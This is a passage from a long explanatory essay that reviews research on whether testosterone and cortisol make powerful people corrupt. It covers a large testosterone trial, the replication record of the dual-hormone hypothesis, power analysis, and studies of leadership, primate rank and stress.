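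That would be a big conclusion to draw from an interaction with a p-value of 0.043, and an earlier study of Chinese students found that testosterone made men respond more to an audience. Kutlikova and colleagues also point to several experiments in which testosterone reduced deception. Lying for gain is closer to corruption than making an ungenerous offer, so those experiments are evidence against the idea that testosterone generally makes people behave badly.

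These findings could all be consistent if testosterone makes people pursue status and the situation determines how. But a theory that predicts meanness, generosity, defiance and honesty in different settings is hard to test unless it specifies in advance which settings lead to which behavior. A simpler explanation for the inconsistency is that many of the studies were small and some of their results were due to chance.

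### The trial of 1,000 men

*Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences* (Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial large enough to check. Between 2018 and 2023, the researchers tested 1,000 men aged 18 to 45 in Ontario. Half took 11 milligrams of testosterone as a nasal gel, and half took a placebo. In earlier work, that dose had raised testosterone levels in the blood by 60 to 80%. Neither the men nor the staff knew who had taken which. After 30 minutes, when testosterone should have been near its peak, the men began tasks for real money. The researchers had published their nine main hypotheses and planned analyses before looking at the data.

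The results supported none of the nine hypotheses. The effects below are the differences between the testosterone and placebo groups, except in the last row, which gives the difference in how strongly the men's donations responded to price.

| Outcome | Effect of testosterone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game, offer out of $10 | 0.055 | −0.085 to 0.194 |
| Ultimatum game, share of unfair offers rejected | 0.015 | −0.026 to 0.056 |
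| Trust game, amount sent out of $10 | 0.078 | −0.235 to 0.392 |
| Trust game, share returned | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Dictator game, amount given out of $10 | −0.037 | −0.296 to 0.223 |
| Share choosing competitive pay | 0.019 | −0.041 to 0.079 |
| Risk measure (higher means more willing to take risks) | 0.019 | −0.011 to 0.050 |
| Loss aversion | 0.032 | −0.096 to 0.159 |
| Charity game, response to the price of giving | −1.908 | −6.924 to 3.108 |

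In the dictator game, men on testosterone gave about 4 cents less out of $10. The interval runs from 30 cents less to 22 cents more, so the hormone could still have a small effect, but not one large enough to make a fair person greedy. In the ultimatum game, the interval runs from 9 cents less to 19 cents more. This excludes both the 45-cent drop in the 2009 study of men and an increase as large as the one in the 2010 study of women, though the effect in women could be different.

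The men's testosterone levels before the dose did not convincingly predict their choices either. Dreber and colleagues mention a separate study of 1,002 people, in which Massaccesi and colleagues measured testosterone in hair and found no significant association with behaviour in the dictator, trust or ultimatum games. Men who thought they had taken testosterone made slightly lower offers, but the effect of this belief was only about a fifth as large as in the earlier study of women.

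The same men also took a test of cognitive reflection, which uses puzzles with a tempting wrong answer that people can avoid by stopping to think. Earlier work had suggested that testosterone made men worse at this, which might help explain rash decisions by people in charge. Knight and colleagues (2026), in *Does Testosterone Affect Cognitive Reflection?*, report the results of this part of the trial, which researchers with opposing views had planned together. Men on testosterone did slightly better, but not significantly so (a difference of 0.118 in log-odds, with a confidence interval from −0.099 to 0.335). They were also significantly less confident in their answers (−0.329, from −0.558 to −0.100), although the researchers had predicted the opposite. Neither result supports the idea that testosterone makes powerful men impulsive and sure of themselves.

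### What a single dose cannot settle

All the participants were men, and they took testosterone only once. Years of high testosterone might change a person in ways that a single dose would not reveal, and exposure before birth or during puberty might shape the brain in other ways. A longer, earlier trial gave 200 women past menopause testosterone, oestrogen or a placebo for four weeks, and found no effect of either hormone on their economic choices. But that trial was much less able to detect small effects, and four weeks is much shorter than a career.

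More seriously for the question of corruption, nobody in the trial of 1,000 men gained power. Each man briefly controlled $10 in the dictator game, but the researchers did not give some men more control than others or ask them to agree on a norm that they could later break. Bendahan and colleagues had predicted that testosterone would make no difference to leaders with little power, so the trial's results are compatible with their claim that testosterone amplifies the effect of having a lot of power.

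The trial does make their explanation less plausible. They suggested that testosterone makes people more eager for rewards and less aware of what others feel. If a rise in testosterone generally had these effects, men who took it should have kept noticeably more of the $10, but they didn't. For the explanation to hold, these tendencies would have to appear only when someone has several followers or a large enough prize, or come from long-term differences between people that a single dose cannot reproduce.

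To test directly whether testosterone amplifies the effect of power, researchers would have to assign both at random and hold the payoffs constant. They would also need many participants, because detecting a difference between two effects in a balanced four-group experiment takes about four times as many people as detecting a single effect of the same size. The trial needed 1,000 men to look for small single effects, whereas the evidence that testosterone amplifies the effect of power on actual misconduct comes from 168 students.

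## The dual-hormone hypothesis and its replication record

Researchers who study testosterone alone mostly find small effects, often inconsistent in direction. This may be because testosterone's influence depends on cortisol. According to the dual-hormone hypothesis, testosterone is associated with dominance and status-seeking only when cortisol is low. If so, a study that averaged across all participants would find a weak relationship even if the relationship was strong among those with low cortisol.

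*Testosterone, Cortisol, and Status-Striving Personality Features* (Grebe, Del Giudice and colleagues, 2019) lists some of the results that led researchers to look for a second hormone. One study found no relation between testosterone and self-reported dominance, another found none between testosterone and aggressive behaviour, and a third linked higher testosterone to lower ratings of leadership ability. Some null results should turn up by chance when a relationship is weak, and small samples, poor measures or a mistaken theory could explain others. But cortisol was an attractive candidate, partly because researchers could measure it in the saliva they had already collected to measure testosterone.

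### How cortisol could block testosterone

The hypothalamus and the pituitary gland help control both testosterone and cortisol, and Grebe and colleagues describe several ways the stress system can suppress the reproductive system. The hypothalamic hormone that starts the release of cortisol also reduces the release of the pituitary hormones that stimulate the testes and ovaries. Cortisol itself can make the pituitary less sensitive, and may act directly on the testes and ovaries. In animals, long periods of stress reduce courtship and mating, although brief stress may have no effect or even increase them.

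These routes explain how stress could lower testosterone, but the hypothesis requires cortisol to weaken the effect of the testosterone that is present, for example by interfering with it in the tissues that respond to it. Suppose two people have the same amount of testosterone in their saliva and only one of them has high cortisol. The measurement already reflects any effect of cortisol on testosterone production, so that effect can't explain why the two behave differently. Some physiological research suggests that cortisol can weaken testosterone's effect, but it is far from showing that this happens in whatever brain circuits make people compete for rank.

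The physiology could also support the opposite prediction. In birds, higher testosterone tends to go with higher corticosterone, which does much the same job as cortisol in humans. One proposal is that stress hormones supply the energy for activities that testosterone encourages. In people, testosterone and cortisol also often rise together during a challenge. If cortisol supplies this energy, testosterone should have a stronger effect when cortisol is high.

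### The two original studies

Mehta and Josephs (2010), in *Testosterone and cortisol jointly regulate dominance*, named the hypothesis and tested it in two studies. In the first, male and female undergraduates worked in pairs to reproduce designs with blocks. They took turns as leader, giving directions while the other student moved the blocks. Seven observers watched recordings and rated each leader on 19 items, such as whether the leader seemed assertive, gave clear instructions or looked shy. Leaders with more testosterone received higher dominance ratings if their cortisol was low, but testosterone made no clear difference if their cortisol was high.

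The second study included only men. Each competed against an opponent and then decided whether to challenge the same person again. Men with more testosterone were more likely to want a rematch if their cortisol was low, but less likely if it was high. This pattern appeared mainly among those who had lost.

The two studies agree about people with low cortisol but not about people with high cortisol, whose testosterone had no effect in one and a reversed effect in the other. The second result also depended on losing, which was not part of the basic hypothesis. UT Austin's press release *Stress Hormone Blocks Testosterone's Effects, Study Shows* (2010) presented the findings as proof that cortisol blocks testosterone's effects, but Mehta and Josephs measured the students' cortisol without changing it. Students with low cortisol may also have been calmer or more used to being watched, and either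 could explain why their testosterone showed in their behaviour.

### The prediction as an equation

Researchers usually test the hypothesis with a regression:

D = b0 + b1·T + b2·C + b3·T·C

D is dominance, T is testosterone and C is cortisol. If all three are standardised, zero is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Collecting the terms that contain T shows that the slope of testosterone, which is the change in dominance for each standard deviation of testosterone, is

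b1 + b3·C

The hypothesis predicts that b3 is negative, so that the slope shrinks as cortisol rises.

Suppose b1 is 0.10 and b3 is −0.10. The slope is then 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 for people whose cortisol is one standard deviation below average, and 0.10 − 0.10 = 0 for people whose cortisol is one standard deviation above. In the low-cortisol group, someone whose testosterone is one standard deviation above average would score 0.40 standard deviations higher on dominance than someone whose testosterone is one standard deviation below. In the high-cortisol group, the two would score the same.

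At two standard deviations above average cortisol, the slope in this example is −0.10. If cortisol blocks testosterone's effect at one level in a straight-line model, it must therefore reverse the effect at a higher level. Whether researchers describe the effect as blocked or reversed depends partly on where the line crosses zero.

The evidence for the hypothesis has to come from b3, the coefficient for the interaction between testosterone and cortisol. A significant testosterone slope at low cortisol and a nonsignificant one at high cortisol are not enough, because the two slopes might be nearly equal, with p-values just on either side of the significance threshold.

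### The pooled effect

In *A meta-analytical evaluation of the dual-hormone hypothesis*, Dekkers, Agelink and colleagues (2019) combined 49 effects on status, dominance, risk-taking, aggression and psychopathy from 33 studies with 8,538 participants. The pooled interaction was in the predicted direction but tiny, at r = −0.061 (p = 0.026), or less than 0.4% of the variation in behaviour. It seemed larger in men than in women and larger for direct measures of status than for other outcomes, though the difference between outcomes was not significant. Individual results varied widely in size and direction.

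When both hormones are standardised and roughly independent, this correlation is close to b3. For b1 we can use 0.054, the overall correlation between basal testosterone and aggression in the meta-analysis by Geniole and colleagues. The slope of testosterone would then be about 0.115 at low cortisol and −0.007 at high cortisol. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but even at low cortisol, testosterone would account for little more than 1% of the differences between people.

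Dekkers and colleagues doubted even this small effect. They found signs that journals had published supportive results more readily than null ones, and that flexible analysis had made some results look more significant than they were. Most of the studies were also too small to detect such an effect reliably.

### How many people a test needs

A study needs roughly 7.85/r² participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual 5% significance level. The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84. A result is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and four studies in five will reach that threshold if the true effect is 0.84 standard errors beyond it. For r = 0.061, a study needs about 2,110 people. The studies that Dekkers and colleagues pooled had an average of about 260, and a study of that size has roughly a 16% chance of detecting a correlation that small.

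Low statistical power also exaggerates the effects that reach significance. With 260 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.12 to be significant, which is twice the pooled estimate. If the pooled estimate is right, every study of that size with a significant result in the predicted direction has reported an effect at least twice its true size. If journals favour such results, the pooled estimate is too high. Detecting a true correlation of 0.03 would take about 8,700 people.

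Interactions are hard to detect partly because estimates of b3 depend mostly on people who are far from average on both hormones, and there are few of them. Measurement error also weakens the interaction more than it weakens the correlation for either hormone alone. If 70% of the variation in each hormone measurement reflects real differences between people, measurement error would shrink testosterone's correlation with behaviour by about 16%. But only about 49% of the variation in the product T·C would be real (0.7 × 0.7, if the hormones are independent), which would shrink the correlation for the interaction by 30%.

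Grebe and colleagues also estimated power at 16%, using a different method. They collected 55 published effects and found no clear trend among them. A single study often contained both supportive and null results. The researchers then examined the p-values of the significant, supportive results. If an effect is real and studies are large enough to detect it, many of these p-values should be very small. Even when studies have only 30% power, 43% of the significant p-values should be below 0.01. But the dual-hormone p-values had a nearly flat distribution. The 16% estimate is imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval from 5% to 44%, and the researchers could not determine whether selective publication explained all the supportive results.

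### Seven unpublished tests

Grebe and colleagues then examined their own data, which they had collected for other purposes. Across seven samples, including romantic couples and a rugby team, they had measured both hormones in 718 people and given them questionnaires about traits such as forcefulness, competitiveness and refusal to submit to others. Nobody had selected these results for publication because they showed the interaction, so they are a useful check on the published record.

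For the traits closest to the hypothesis, the average interaction was 0.06 in men and −0.03 in women. Across all traits, it was 0.02 in both sexes, slightly in the wrong direction. No interaction for any single trait was significant. The largest in men was 0.28, for dominance among the 40 rugby players, which would mean that high cortisol strengthened the relationship between testosterone and dominance.

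Most of the measures in these data were self-reports, and people may not know how domineering they are, although in one sample the researchers also asked romantic partners and got similar answers. Because the samples were small, most provided only weak evidence that there was no interaction. The average across all of them is more informative, and it does not support the hypothesis.

### Cheating and other reversals

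Several studies have found the opposite of the predicted pattern. In an experiment, Denson and colleagues found that higher testosterone was associated with more aggression towards a competitor when cortisol was high. Barel and colleagues found the same for self-reported risk-taking.

The reversal most relevant to corruption comes from Lee, Gino and colleagues (2015), in *Hormones and ethics*. They paid people according to their scores on a maths test and let them grade their own answers. Inverse's *Cheaters have higher testosterone and cortisol levels* reports 117 participants. People with both high testosterone and high cortisol before the test were more likely to exaggerate their scores, and the cheaters' hormone levels were lower afterwards. Lee and colleagues had expected cheating to relieve stress, and cortisol to fall more in people who cheated more.

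Perhaps testosterone makes people less afraid of punishment and more drawn to rewards, while stress gives them a reason to seek relief. But if high cortisol blocks testosterone's effects, as Mehta and Josephs proposed, testosterone should matter least in people with high cortisol. The two results, both from papers Josephs co-wrote, can be reconciled if dominance and dishonesty work differently, but then we can learn little about corruption from evidence about dominance.

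In UT Austin's *Hormones influence unethical behavior* (2015), Josephs concludes that moral appeals and threats of punishment may not prevent cheating. Measuring hormones before and after a test is a weak basis for that claim. Who handled the data also matters, because Francesca Gino, a co-author of *Hormones and ethics*, was later accused of fabricating data in other papers, which Gino denies. Many Co-Authors, a project in which Gino's collaborators report who collected the data for their joint papers, does not attribute data collection for either of the paper's two studies to Gino.

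Henderson, Thoelen and colleagues (2018) ran a stricter test of whether the two hormones act together on honesty. In *Testosterone administration on men's honesty*, they gave 242 men either testosterone gel or a placebo. About seven hours later, each man rolled a die in private and received as many dollars as the number he reported. Men in both groups lied. Those given testosterone reported slightly lower numbers, but the difference of 0.17 standard deviations was not significant. Henderson and colleagues found no evidence that cortisol changed testosterone's effect. With 242 men, they could have missed a small interaction but should have detected a strong one in either direction.

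### Newly emerged leaders

Most tests of the hypothesis use basal hormone levels. Vongas, Al Hajj and Fiset (2020), in *Leader emergence and affective empathy*, argue that researchers should look at how hormones change when people compete for rank. They ran a leadership contest among 96 men and measured changes in both hormones, as well as personal distress, the anxiety a person feels on seeing someone else in pain.

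This outcome is closer to corruption than ratings of assertiveness are, because a leader untroubled by other people's pain might find it easier to harm them. An earlier study of business students had linked high testosterone and low cortisol to lower self-reported empathy. Vongas and colleagues therefore expected rising testosterone to reduce distress when cortisol fell, but it was associated with more distress.

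They respond by questioning whether distress is a weakness in a leader. That may be a fair point about leadership, but it does not make the prediction correct. Distress is also different from concern for others, because distressed people may mainly want to end their own discomfort and could do so by walking away. The experiment was small, and the leaders did not go on to make decisions that could help or hurt anyone, so it provides only weak evidence about how hormones affect the use of power.

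Vongas and colleagues found a clearer role for personality. Among the men who emerged as leaders, testosterone rose more in those with a strong unconscious desire to influence others for their own benefit. A position's effect on a person's hormones may therefore depend on what that person wanted from it.

### Hormones in hair

A single saliva sample is a poor guide to a person's usual testosterone or cortisol level, because both hormones vary over the day and respond to events. Hair accumulates hormones as it grows, so three centimetres of it reflect roughly the last three months. In *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations*, Massaccesi, Johnson-Ferguson and colleagues (2024) measured both hormones in hair from 1,002 people in Zurich aged 19 to 22, about half of them women. The participants also played several games for real money.

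The table gives the interaction for five decisions. Each figure is the change in testosterone's slope, in points, per standard deviation of cortisol. Ten points were worth one Swiss franc.

| Decision | Possible range | Interaction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, amount given | 0 to 150 | −0.44 | −2.32 to 1.24 |
| Ultimatum game, amount offered | 0 to 150 | −0.34 | −1.97 to 1.32 |
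| Ultimatum game, smallest acceptable offer | 0 to 150 | 0.27 | −1.26 to 1.79 |
| Trust game, amount returned | 0 to 200 | 0.90 | −1.53 to 3.19 |
| Public goods game, contribution | 0 to 50 | 0.38 | −0.57 to 1.38 |

In the public goods game, four players chose how much to put into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and shared out equally. None of the interactions between testosterone and cortisol was significant, and the intervals included only small effects. In the dictator game, a one-standard-deviation difference in cortisol changed testosterone's slope by at most about two points out of 150. Cortisol also did not significantly change how testosterone related to the decision to trust another player or to self-reported aggression.

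Even this study had only about a 50% chance of detecting a correlation as small as −0.061, so it cannot rule out the effect that Dekkers and colleagues estimated. Hair colour, contraceptives and drug use can also affect hormone measurements from hair. Testosterone at first seemed to predict less trust and more aggression, but neither result was significant once the researchers allowed for such factors.

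Some smaller hair studies support the hypothesis. For example, *No Evidence for a Relationship Between Hair Testosterone Concentrations and 2D:4D Ratio* reports an interaction between the two hormones in men's risk-taking, but its authors warn that their sample included few men. The larger Zurich study deserves more weight, although it measured different behaviour.

### Risk-taking

Taking risks is one way to gain rank, so researchers often use risk-taking to test the hypothesis. Sánchez Rodríguez, Bailo and colleagues (2026), in *No relationship between testosterone and risk aversion*, combined 94 effects from 52 studies with 17,340 participants. The average correlation between testosterone and risk-taking was −0.002, with a confidence interval from −0.043 to 0.039. More than half of the effects were based on relative finger length, a doubtful indicator of testosterone exposure before birth,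 but excluding those effects made little difference.

Sánchez Rodríguez and colleagues found only seven studies of both testosterone and cortisol, which they considered too few to combine, so their meta-analysis did not test whether cortisol matters. They concluded that the evidence was insufficient.

Their main result still bears on the hypothesis. If testosterone increased risk-taking at low cortisol and had no effect at high cortisol, its average effect across everyone should be positive, yet it was close to zero. This fits the hypothesis only if the effect at low cortisol is very small or an opposite effect at high cortisol cancels it out. For the effects to cancel, cortisol would have to reverse the effect of testosterone, which is a stronger claim than that cortisol blocks it.

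### How analysis can produce an interaction

Researchers can test the hypothesis in many ways. For each of the two hormones, they can use the basal level or the change in level, which gives four combinations. They can compare each person's testosterone with that of others of the same sex or with everyone's, and can handle outliers and the time of day in different ways. If they find no interaction overall, they can look for one among people who lost a competition or people with a particular personality.

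Suppose there is no real effect and a researcher tests four combinations of hormone measures on each of two outcomes. If the eight tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Tests on the same people overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but still well above 5%. A false positive can arise this way without dishonesty, because each choice may seem reasonable. Grebe and colleagues say that they are not accusing anyone, and that small samples and selective publication could have produced the same flat distribution of p-values.

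Researchers can also be flexible about which outcomes count as dominance. Grebe and colleagues compare two studies of the ultimatum game. In one, high basal testosterone with falling cortisol predicted that people would reject unfair offers. In the other, rising testosterone with falling cortisol predicted that they would accept them. Researchers can interpret rejecting an offer as defending status and accepting it as pursuing money, but if both count as dominance, almost any result would support the hypothesis.

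Researchers can prevent this by publishing their predictions and analysis plan beforehand. Reynolds, Makhanova and colleagues (2021) did so in *Testosterone and cortisol do not predict rejecting harm or maximizing outcomes*, which tested moral dilemmas such as whether to kill one person to save five. Neither hormone predicted people's choices.

Saliva tests leave still more room for error. In the samples that Grebe and colleagues analysed, testosterone readings typically varied by only about 6% when the laboratory repeated a test in the same batch, and by about 8% between batches. A larger problem is that cortisol is highest soon after waking and rises when people are nervous, so a sample taken at the start of an experiment may mostly reflect how early someone got up or how nervous they are about being in a laboratory. Most studies also detect the hormones with antibodies that can react to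 similar molecules, which matters most at the low testosterone levels found in women.

### The defence

In a 2020 review, Erik Knight, Mehta and colleagues defended the hypothesis but accepted that the evidence was mixed. They argued that the interaction may depend on the situation and the person, and that researchers need a more specific theory and better methods to find it. If so, the average effect could be small even if the effect is strong in some settings and reversed in others.

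Poor measures could explain some of the null results, but not all of them. Questionnaires about personality may miss what people do in a real contest, and the Zurich participants played anonymously in separate cubicles, where they had little rank to gain. But five of the 21 significant dual-hormone effects that Grebe and colleagues counted also came from self-reports, so dismissing questionnaires means giving up some of the supporting evidence too. The Zurich study and the trial of honesty both measured behaviour with real money at stake, and neither found an interaction.

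Changes in hormones might matter more than basal levels, but the best-matched test of that idea, in newly emerged leaders, found the opposite of what the researchers predicted. Measuring hormones repeatedly has not clearly strengthened the evidence either. In *Day-to-day associations between testosterone, sexual desire and courtship efforts in young men*, cortisol did not change how testosterone related to men's courtship effort, though courtship is not the same as competition for rank.

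Adding conditions to the theory also means that testing it takes more people. For example, the interaction might appear in losers but not in winners. Detecting a difference of 0.061 between the interactions in two equal groups would take about 8,440 people, four times as many as detecting a single interaction of that size. All the studies described here had far fewer. If researchers notice such a condition only after seeing their data, it should count as a new hypothesis for someone else to test.

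Mehta and Knight co-authored Dreber and colleagues' trial of 1,000 men, one of the few experiments large enough to detect simple effects. PsyPost's *Contrary to popular belief, a testosterone boost doesn’t make men overconfident* reports suggestive evidence from the trial's reasoning test that testosterone had a more favourable effect in men with higher cortisol. It is hard to say whether this supports the hypothesis, since solving puzzles is not a form of dominance.

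A decisive experiment would give people testosterone or a placebo, and cortisol or a placebo, in all four combinations. It would use one measure of status-seeking, chosen beforehand, and at least a few thousand participants. If cortisol blocks testosterone's effect on status-seeking, testosterone should have an effect only in people who did not receive cortisol.

### Seeking rank and using power

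Even a successful experiment of this kind would show only that the hormones affect how people seek rank. The students in the first study earned high dominance ratings by showing confidence and giving clear instructions, which doesn't violate any norm, and the men in the second didn't abuse anyone by wanting another chance to win.

The best evidence from people with real authority also concerns how far they have risen. In *The Interaction of Testosterone and Cortisol Is Associated with Attained Status*, Sherman, Lerner and colleagues reported a link between testosterone and number of subordinates among male executives with low cortisol, but did not examine how they treated those subordinates.

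Power could corrupt people partly through cortisol if gaining power lowered cortisol and this strengthened the influence of testosterone. The pooled interaction suggests that this effect would be very small. If a promotion lowered a manager's cortisol by half a standard deviation, the slope of testosterone would rise by about 0.03. A manager one standard deviation above average in testosterone would then become about 0.03 standard deviations more domineering, and a manager one standard deviation below average would become less domineering by the same amount. *Hormones and ethics* suggests that a fall in cortisol would have the opposite effect on dishonesty, making people with high testosterone less likely to cheat.

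## Cortisol and the claim that power protects its holders from stress

Low cortisol might corrupt people independently of testosterone. *Does Power Corrupt?* (Carney, 2012), the abstract of a talk by Carney, who led the power-posing experiment, asks whether power corrupts people or "simply" buffers them against stress. The idea is that power gives people control over events, control weakens their response to stress, and calmer people feel less distress when they lie or hurt someone. If that distress was part of what restrained them, they will misbehave more. In the model of a leader who breaks a norm, power would lower c, the felt cost, by calming the leader.

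For this to work, power has to reduce stress, and reduced stress has to increase wrongdoing. Either could be true without the other.

### From the brain to the adrenal glands and back

The stress response begins when the brain detects or expects a threat. Nerves carry a fast signal to the inner part of the adrenal glands, which release adrenaline and noradrenaline within seconds. A slower signal travels through the blood and triggers the release of cortisol. The hypothalamus sends corticotropin-releasing hormone to the pituitary, which sends a second hormone, ACTH, to the adrenal glands. Blood cortisol rises over the following minutes.

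Cortisol makes more energy available to the muscles, while growth, digestion and reproduction slow down. It also acts on the hypothalamus and the pituitary, which then release less of their own hormones, so the response shuts itself off. Prolonged stress can damage this feedback. Sapolsky (2005), in *The Influence of Social Hierarchy on Primate Health*, reports that animals under the most social stress have high cortisol even at rest, and that their brains respond less to the signal to stop the response.

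Expecting trouble can start the stress response even if none comes. According to Sapolsky, people under such stress typically feel unable to control or predict events, which is why power might relieve it. But cortisol also rises when someone runs for a bus, so a high level doesn't always mean distress.

Cortisol also acts too slowly to stop a person from telling a spontaneous lie. The restraint would have to come from dread beforehand or from remembering how unpleasant the last lie was.

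### Calm leaders

For *Leadership is associated with lower levels of stress* (2012), Sherman, Lee and colleagues recruited military officers and government officials from an executive course at Harvard, along with people from the Boston area. Participants who managed other people counted as leaders. Each participant gave one saliva sample at about 3:30 in the afternoon and filled in an anxiety questionnaire.

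The 148 leaders had cortisol levels 0.54 standard deviations below those of the 65 non-leaders. If the levels follow a bell curve, the average leader had less cortisol than about 70% of non-leaders. Leaders also reported less anxiety. Both differences remained after the researchers adjusted for sex, age, education, income and mood.

Leaders typically woke at 6:00, an hour and a half before the non-leaders. Cortisol falls during the day, so by mid-afternoon the leaders should have had less of it even if both groups were equally stressed. The difference in cortisol was still significant after Sherman and colleagues adjusted for waking time, but a single sample is a rough guide to how much stress someone is under.

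A second study included 88 leaders, 75 of whom provided usable saliva samples. Leaders with more subordinates and more authority had lower cortisol and less anxiety. Sherman and colleagues proposed that a sense of control explained both results, but their data support that explanation much better for anxiety than for cortisol.

| Outcome | Total relation to leadership level | Leadership level to sense of control | Sense of control to outcome | Product of the two links |
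|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortisol | −0.36 | 0.36 | −0.20 (p = 0.09) | −0.07 |
| Anxiety | −0.23 | 0.36 | −0.61 (p < 0.001) | −0.22 |

Sense of control accounted for nearly all of the relation between leadership and anxiety, but only about a fifth of the relation between leadership and cortisol. The questionnaire measured control with statements such as "I can get people to listen to what I say", which come close to describing power itself. Cortisol and anxiety were almost unrelated in both studies (r = 0.06), so a leader with low cortisol did not necessarily feel calm.

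The larger problem is that Sherman and colleagues measured everything at one time. They acknowledge that people who are hard to upset may be more likely to become leaders. Selection can badly mislead, as it did in a 1958 experiment on monkeys. Researchers reported that "executive" monkeys, which could control electric shocks, developed more ulcers than monkeys that could not, and many people took this as evidence that responsibility harms health. It later emerged that the researchers had chosen the more emotionally reactive monkeys to be the executives.

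The evidence that control itself reduces stress is better. Fielder and colleagues (2025), in *Sense of control buffers against stress*, used a task whose settings predicted how much control 674 people felt they had, and concluded that feeling in control protects against stress. But control over a task doesn't require power over other people, and a manager with power over a hundred people can still have little control over the budget. In Sherman's second study, the number of people a leader managed directly was not significantly related to sense of control.

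### Rank and stress in other primates

Researchers can follow animals for years, know exactly who outranks whom, and check whether rank or stress came first. Sapolsky reports that when researchers measured captive animals before putting them into groups, the animals' physiology did not predict the rank they later reached. In those animals, at least, rank seems to have caused the differences in stress.

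High-ranking animals do not always have lower levels of stress hormones. Dominant dwarf mongooses and African wild dogs fight often to keep their position, and they have the highest levels in their groups. In savanna baboons and rhesus monkeys, where a look is often enough to make a subordinate give way, subordinates usually have the highest levels. A meta-analysis that Sapolsky describes found that subordinate primates had raised stress hormones mainly when they faced frequent stressors and had little social support and few relatives nearby.

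*A Pacific Culture among Wild Baboons* (Sapolsky and Share, 2004) describes a troop of olive baboons in Kenya whose more aggressive males died of tuberculosis after eating infected meat from a tourist lodge's rubbish pit. The surviving males were unusually peaceful. Ten years later they had all gone, but the males who had since joined the troop behaved the same way. Their hierarchy was about as stable as in other troops, but high-ranking males seldom harassed those far below them. Low-ranking males no longer had the raised stress hormones that Sapolsky had found in the troop before the outbreak. The later sample included only ten males, but the finding suggests that high rank protects a baboon from stress partly by sparing him the bullying that others suffer.

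Holding the top rank may itself be stressful. *Life at the Top* (Gesquiere et al., 2011) measured hormones in 4,543 samples of droppings collected over nine years from 125 male baboons in Amboseli, Kenya. Stress hormones generally rose as rank fell, but the top-ranked (alpha) males had higher levels than males ranked second to eighth, and similar levels to those near the bottom. Males who held both of the top two ranks at different times had higher levels as alphas (p = 0.036), so the difference was not only due to which males reached the top.

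Alphas had 17% more aggressive encounters than second-ranking males and spent 29% more time guarding fertile females. The researchers thought the strain of being an alpha was mostly physical. A later study of 204 males supports this, according to Duke Today's *Being a Ladies' Man Comes at a Price for Alpha Male Baboons* (2025). Alphas had 6% more stress hormone than other males and lower levels of a thyroid hormone that falls when animals burn more energy than they eat. Levels of both hormones varied with the time a male spent guarding females, but not with how often he threatened or attacked other males.

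This finding is of little use for judging stress in chief executives, who rarely miss meals to follow a mate. Marmot and Sapolsky (2014), in *Of Baboons and Men*, warn against any "simple read-across" from monkeys to people. Humans also belong to several hierarchies at once. In a commentary on Sherman's study, excerpted in Bownds's *Physiological benefits of leadership* (2012), Sapolsky notes that people tend to care most about the hierarchy in which they rank highest. For example, a junior clerk who leads a church may feel important despite ranking low at work.

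### Secure and insecure managers

Sapolsky found that high-ranking olive baboons lost their hormonal advantage when the hierarchy became unstable, although his early work included only one unstable season. In Amboseli, Gesquiere and colleagues found that instability raised stress hormones overall but did not change how they varied with rank (p = 0.85 for the interaction).

Erik Knight and Pranjal Mehta tested the effect of instability on people. *Psychosocial and Endocrine Antecedents of Responses to Social-Evaluative Stress* (Knight, 2017) describes the experiment in detail. Knight and Mehta told 118 students that each would be either the "manager" or the "builder" in a puzzle task. The manager would direct the builder and decide how to split bonus money. Knight and Mehta assigned the roles at random, but the students believed that the roles reflected their leadership skills.

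Before the puzzle, every student gave a five-minute speech about their fitness for a job and did five minutes of mental arithmetic, both in front of a panel. Half had been told that their performance could change their role, and the other half that it could not. The researchers measured cortisol before the speech and arithmetic, immediately afterwards, and 20 and 40 minutes later.

Managers with secure roles had a smaller cortisol response than managers who might lose theirs (p = 0.005). Forty minutes later, cortisol was still above its starting level in the managers who might lose their roles but had fallen in those with secure roles. Security made no difference to the builders' cortisol. Secure managers also felt more in control than secure builders, but managers and builders felt equally in control when the roles could change.

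This is the best evidence that rank can cause calm, because the researchers assigned both rank and security, but it is still modest. Each group had fewer than 30 people, and the interaction between rank and security was significant but not strongly so (p = 0.030 for the immediate response). Most of the contrast was between secure and insecure managers. The comparison between secure managers and secure builders matters most for the claim that power protects, and Knight reports a significant difference in cortisol between them only at 40 minutes (p = 0.031). As Knight points out, the manager's role also combined power with status, so either could have produced the effect.

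Other research with the same speech and arithmetic test found the reverse. A review, *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm to study how people respond to threat in social interactions*, describes a study of students in a residence hall in which only those who considered themselves high in status had the usual rise in cortisol. Among army recruits, those rated highly by their comrades had the strongest response. These studies concerned status rather than power, and neither assigned it at random. Perhaps respected people have more to lose by performing badly in front of a panel.

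Testosterone could also work against the calming effect. In another of Knight's experiments, testosterone increased men's cortisol response to the test compared with a placebo, especially in men with dominant personalities. So if power did raise testosterone, it might make some holders more reactive to stress.

Secure power plausibly reduces stress, though the effect on cortisol may be small and the evidence from real leaders can't show what causes what. The claim that power reduces stress in all circumstances is much less plausible.

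### Does less stress make people more dishonest?

*People with Power are Better Liars*, by Carney, Yap and colleagues, describes the main experiment on this question, which randomly assigned 47 people to be leaders or subordinates. Each leader had a large office, summoned a subordinate from a small one to discuss staff bonuses, and decided how much of a $20 paycheck the subordinate would get.

Half the participants then received computer instructions to steal a $100 bill hidden in a pile of books. An interviewer who didn't know who had stolen the money questioned everyone. Anyone who convinced the interviewer of their innocence kept $100 and entered a draw for $500 more, but only the thieves had to lie to do so.

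Carney and colleagues used five measures of strain: feelings such as guilt, performance on a test of mental control, cortisol, small one-sided shrugs, and faster speech. Subordinates who lied showed more strain than the other three groups on the first four measures, with effects equivalent to correlations of 0.31 to 0.38. The result for speech fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers concluded that powerful liars look and feel like people telling the truth.

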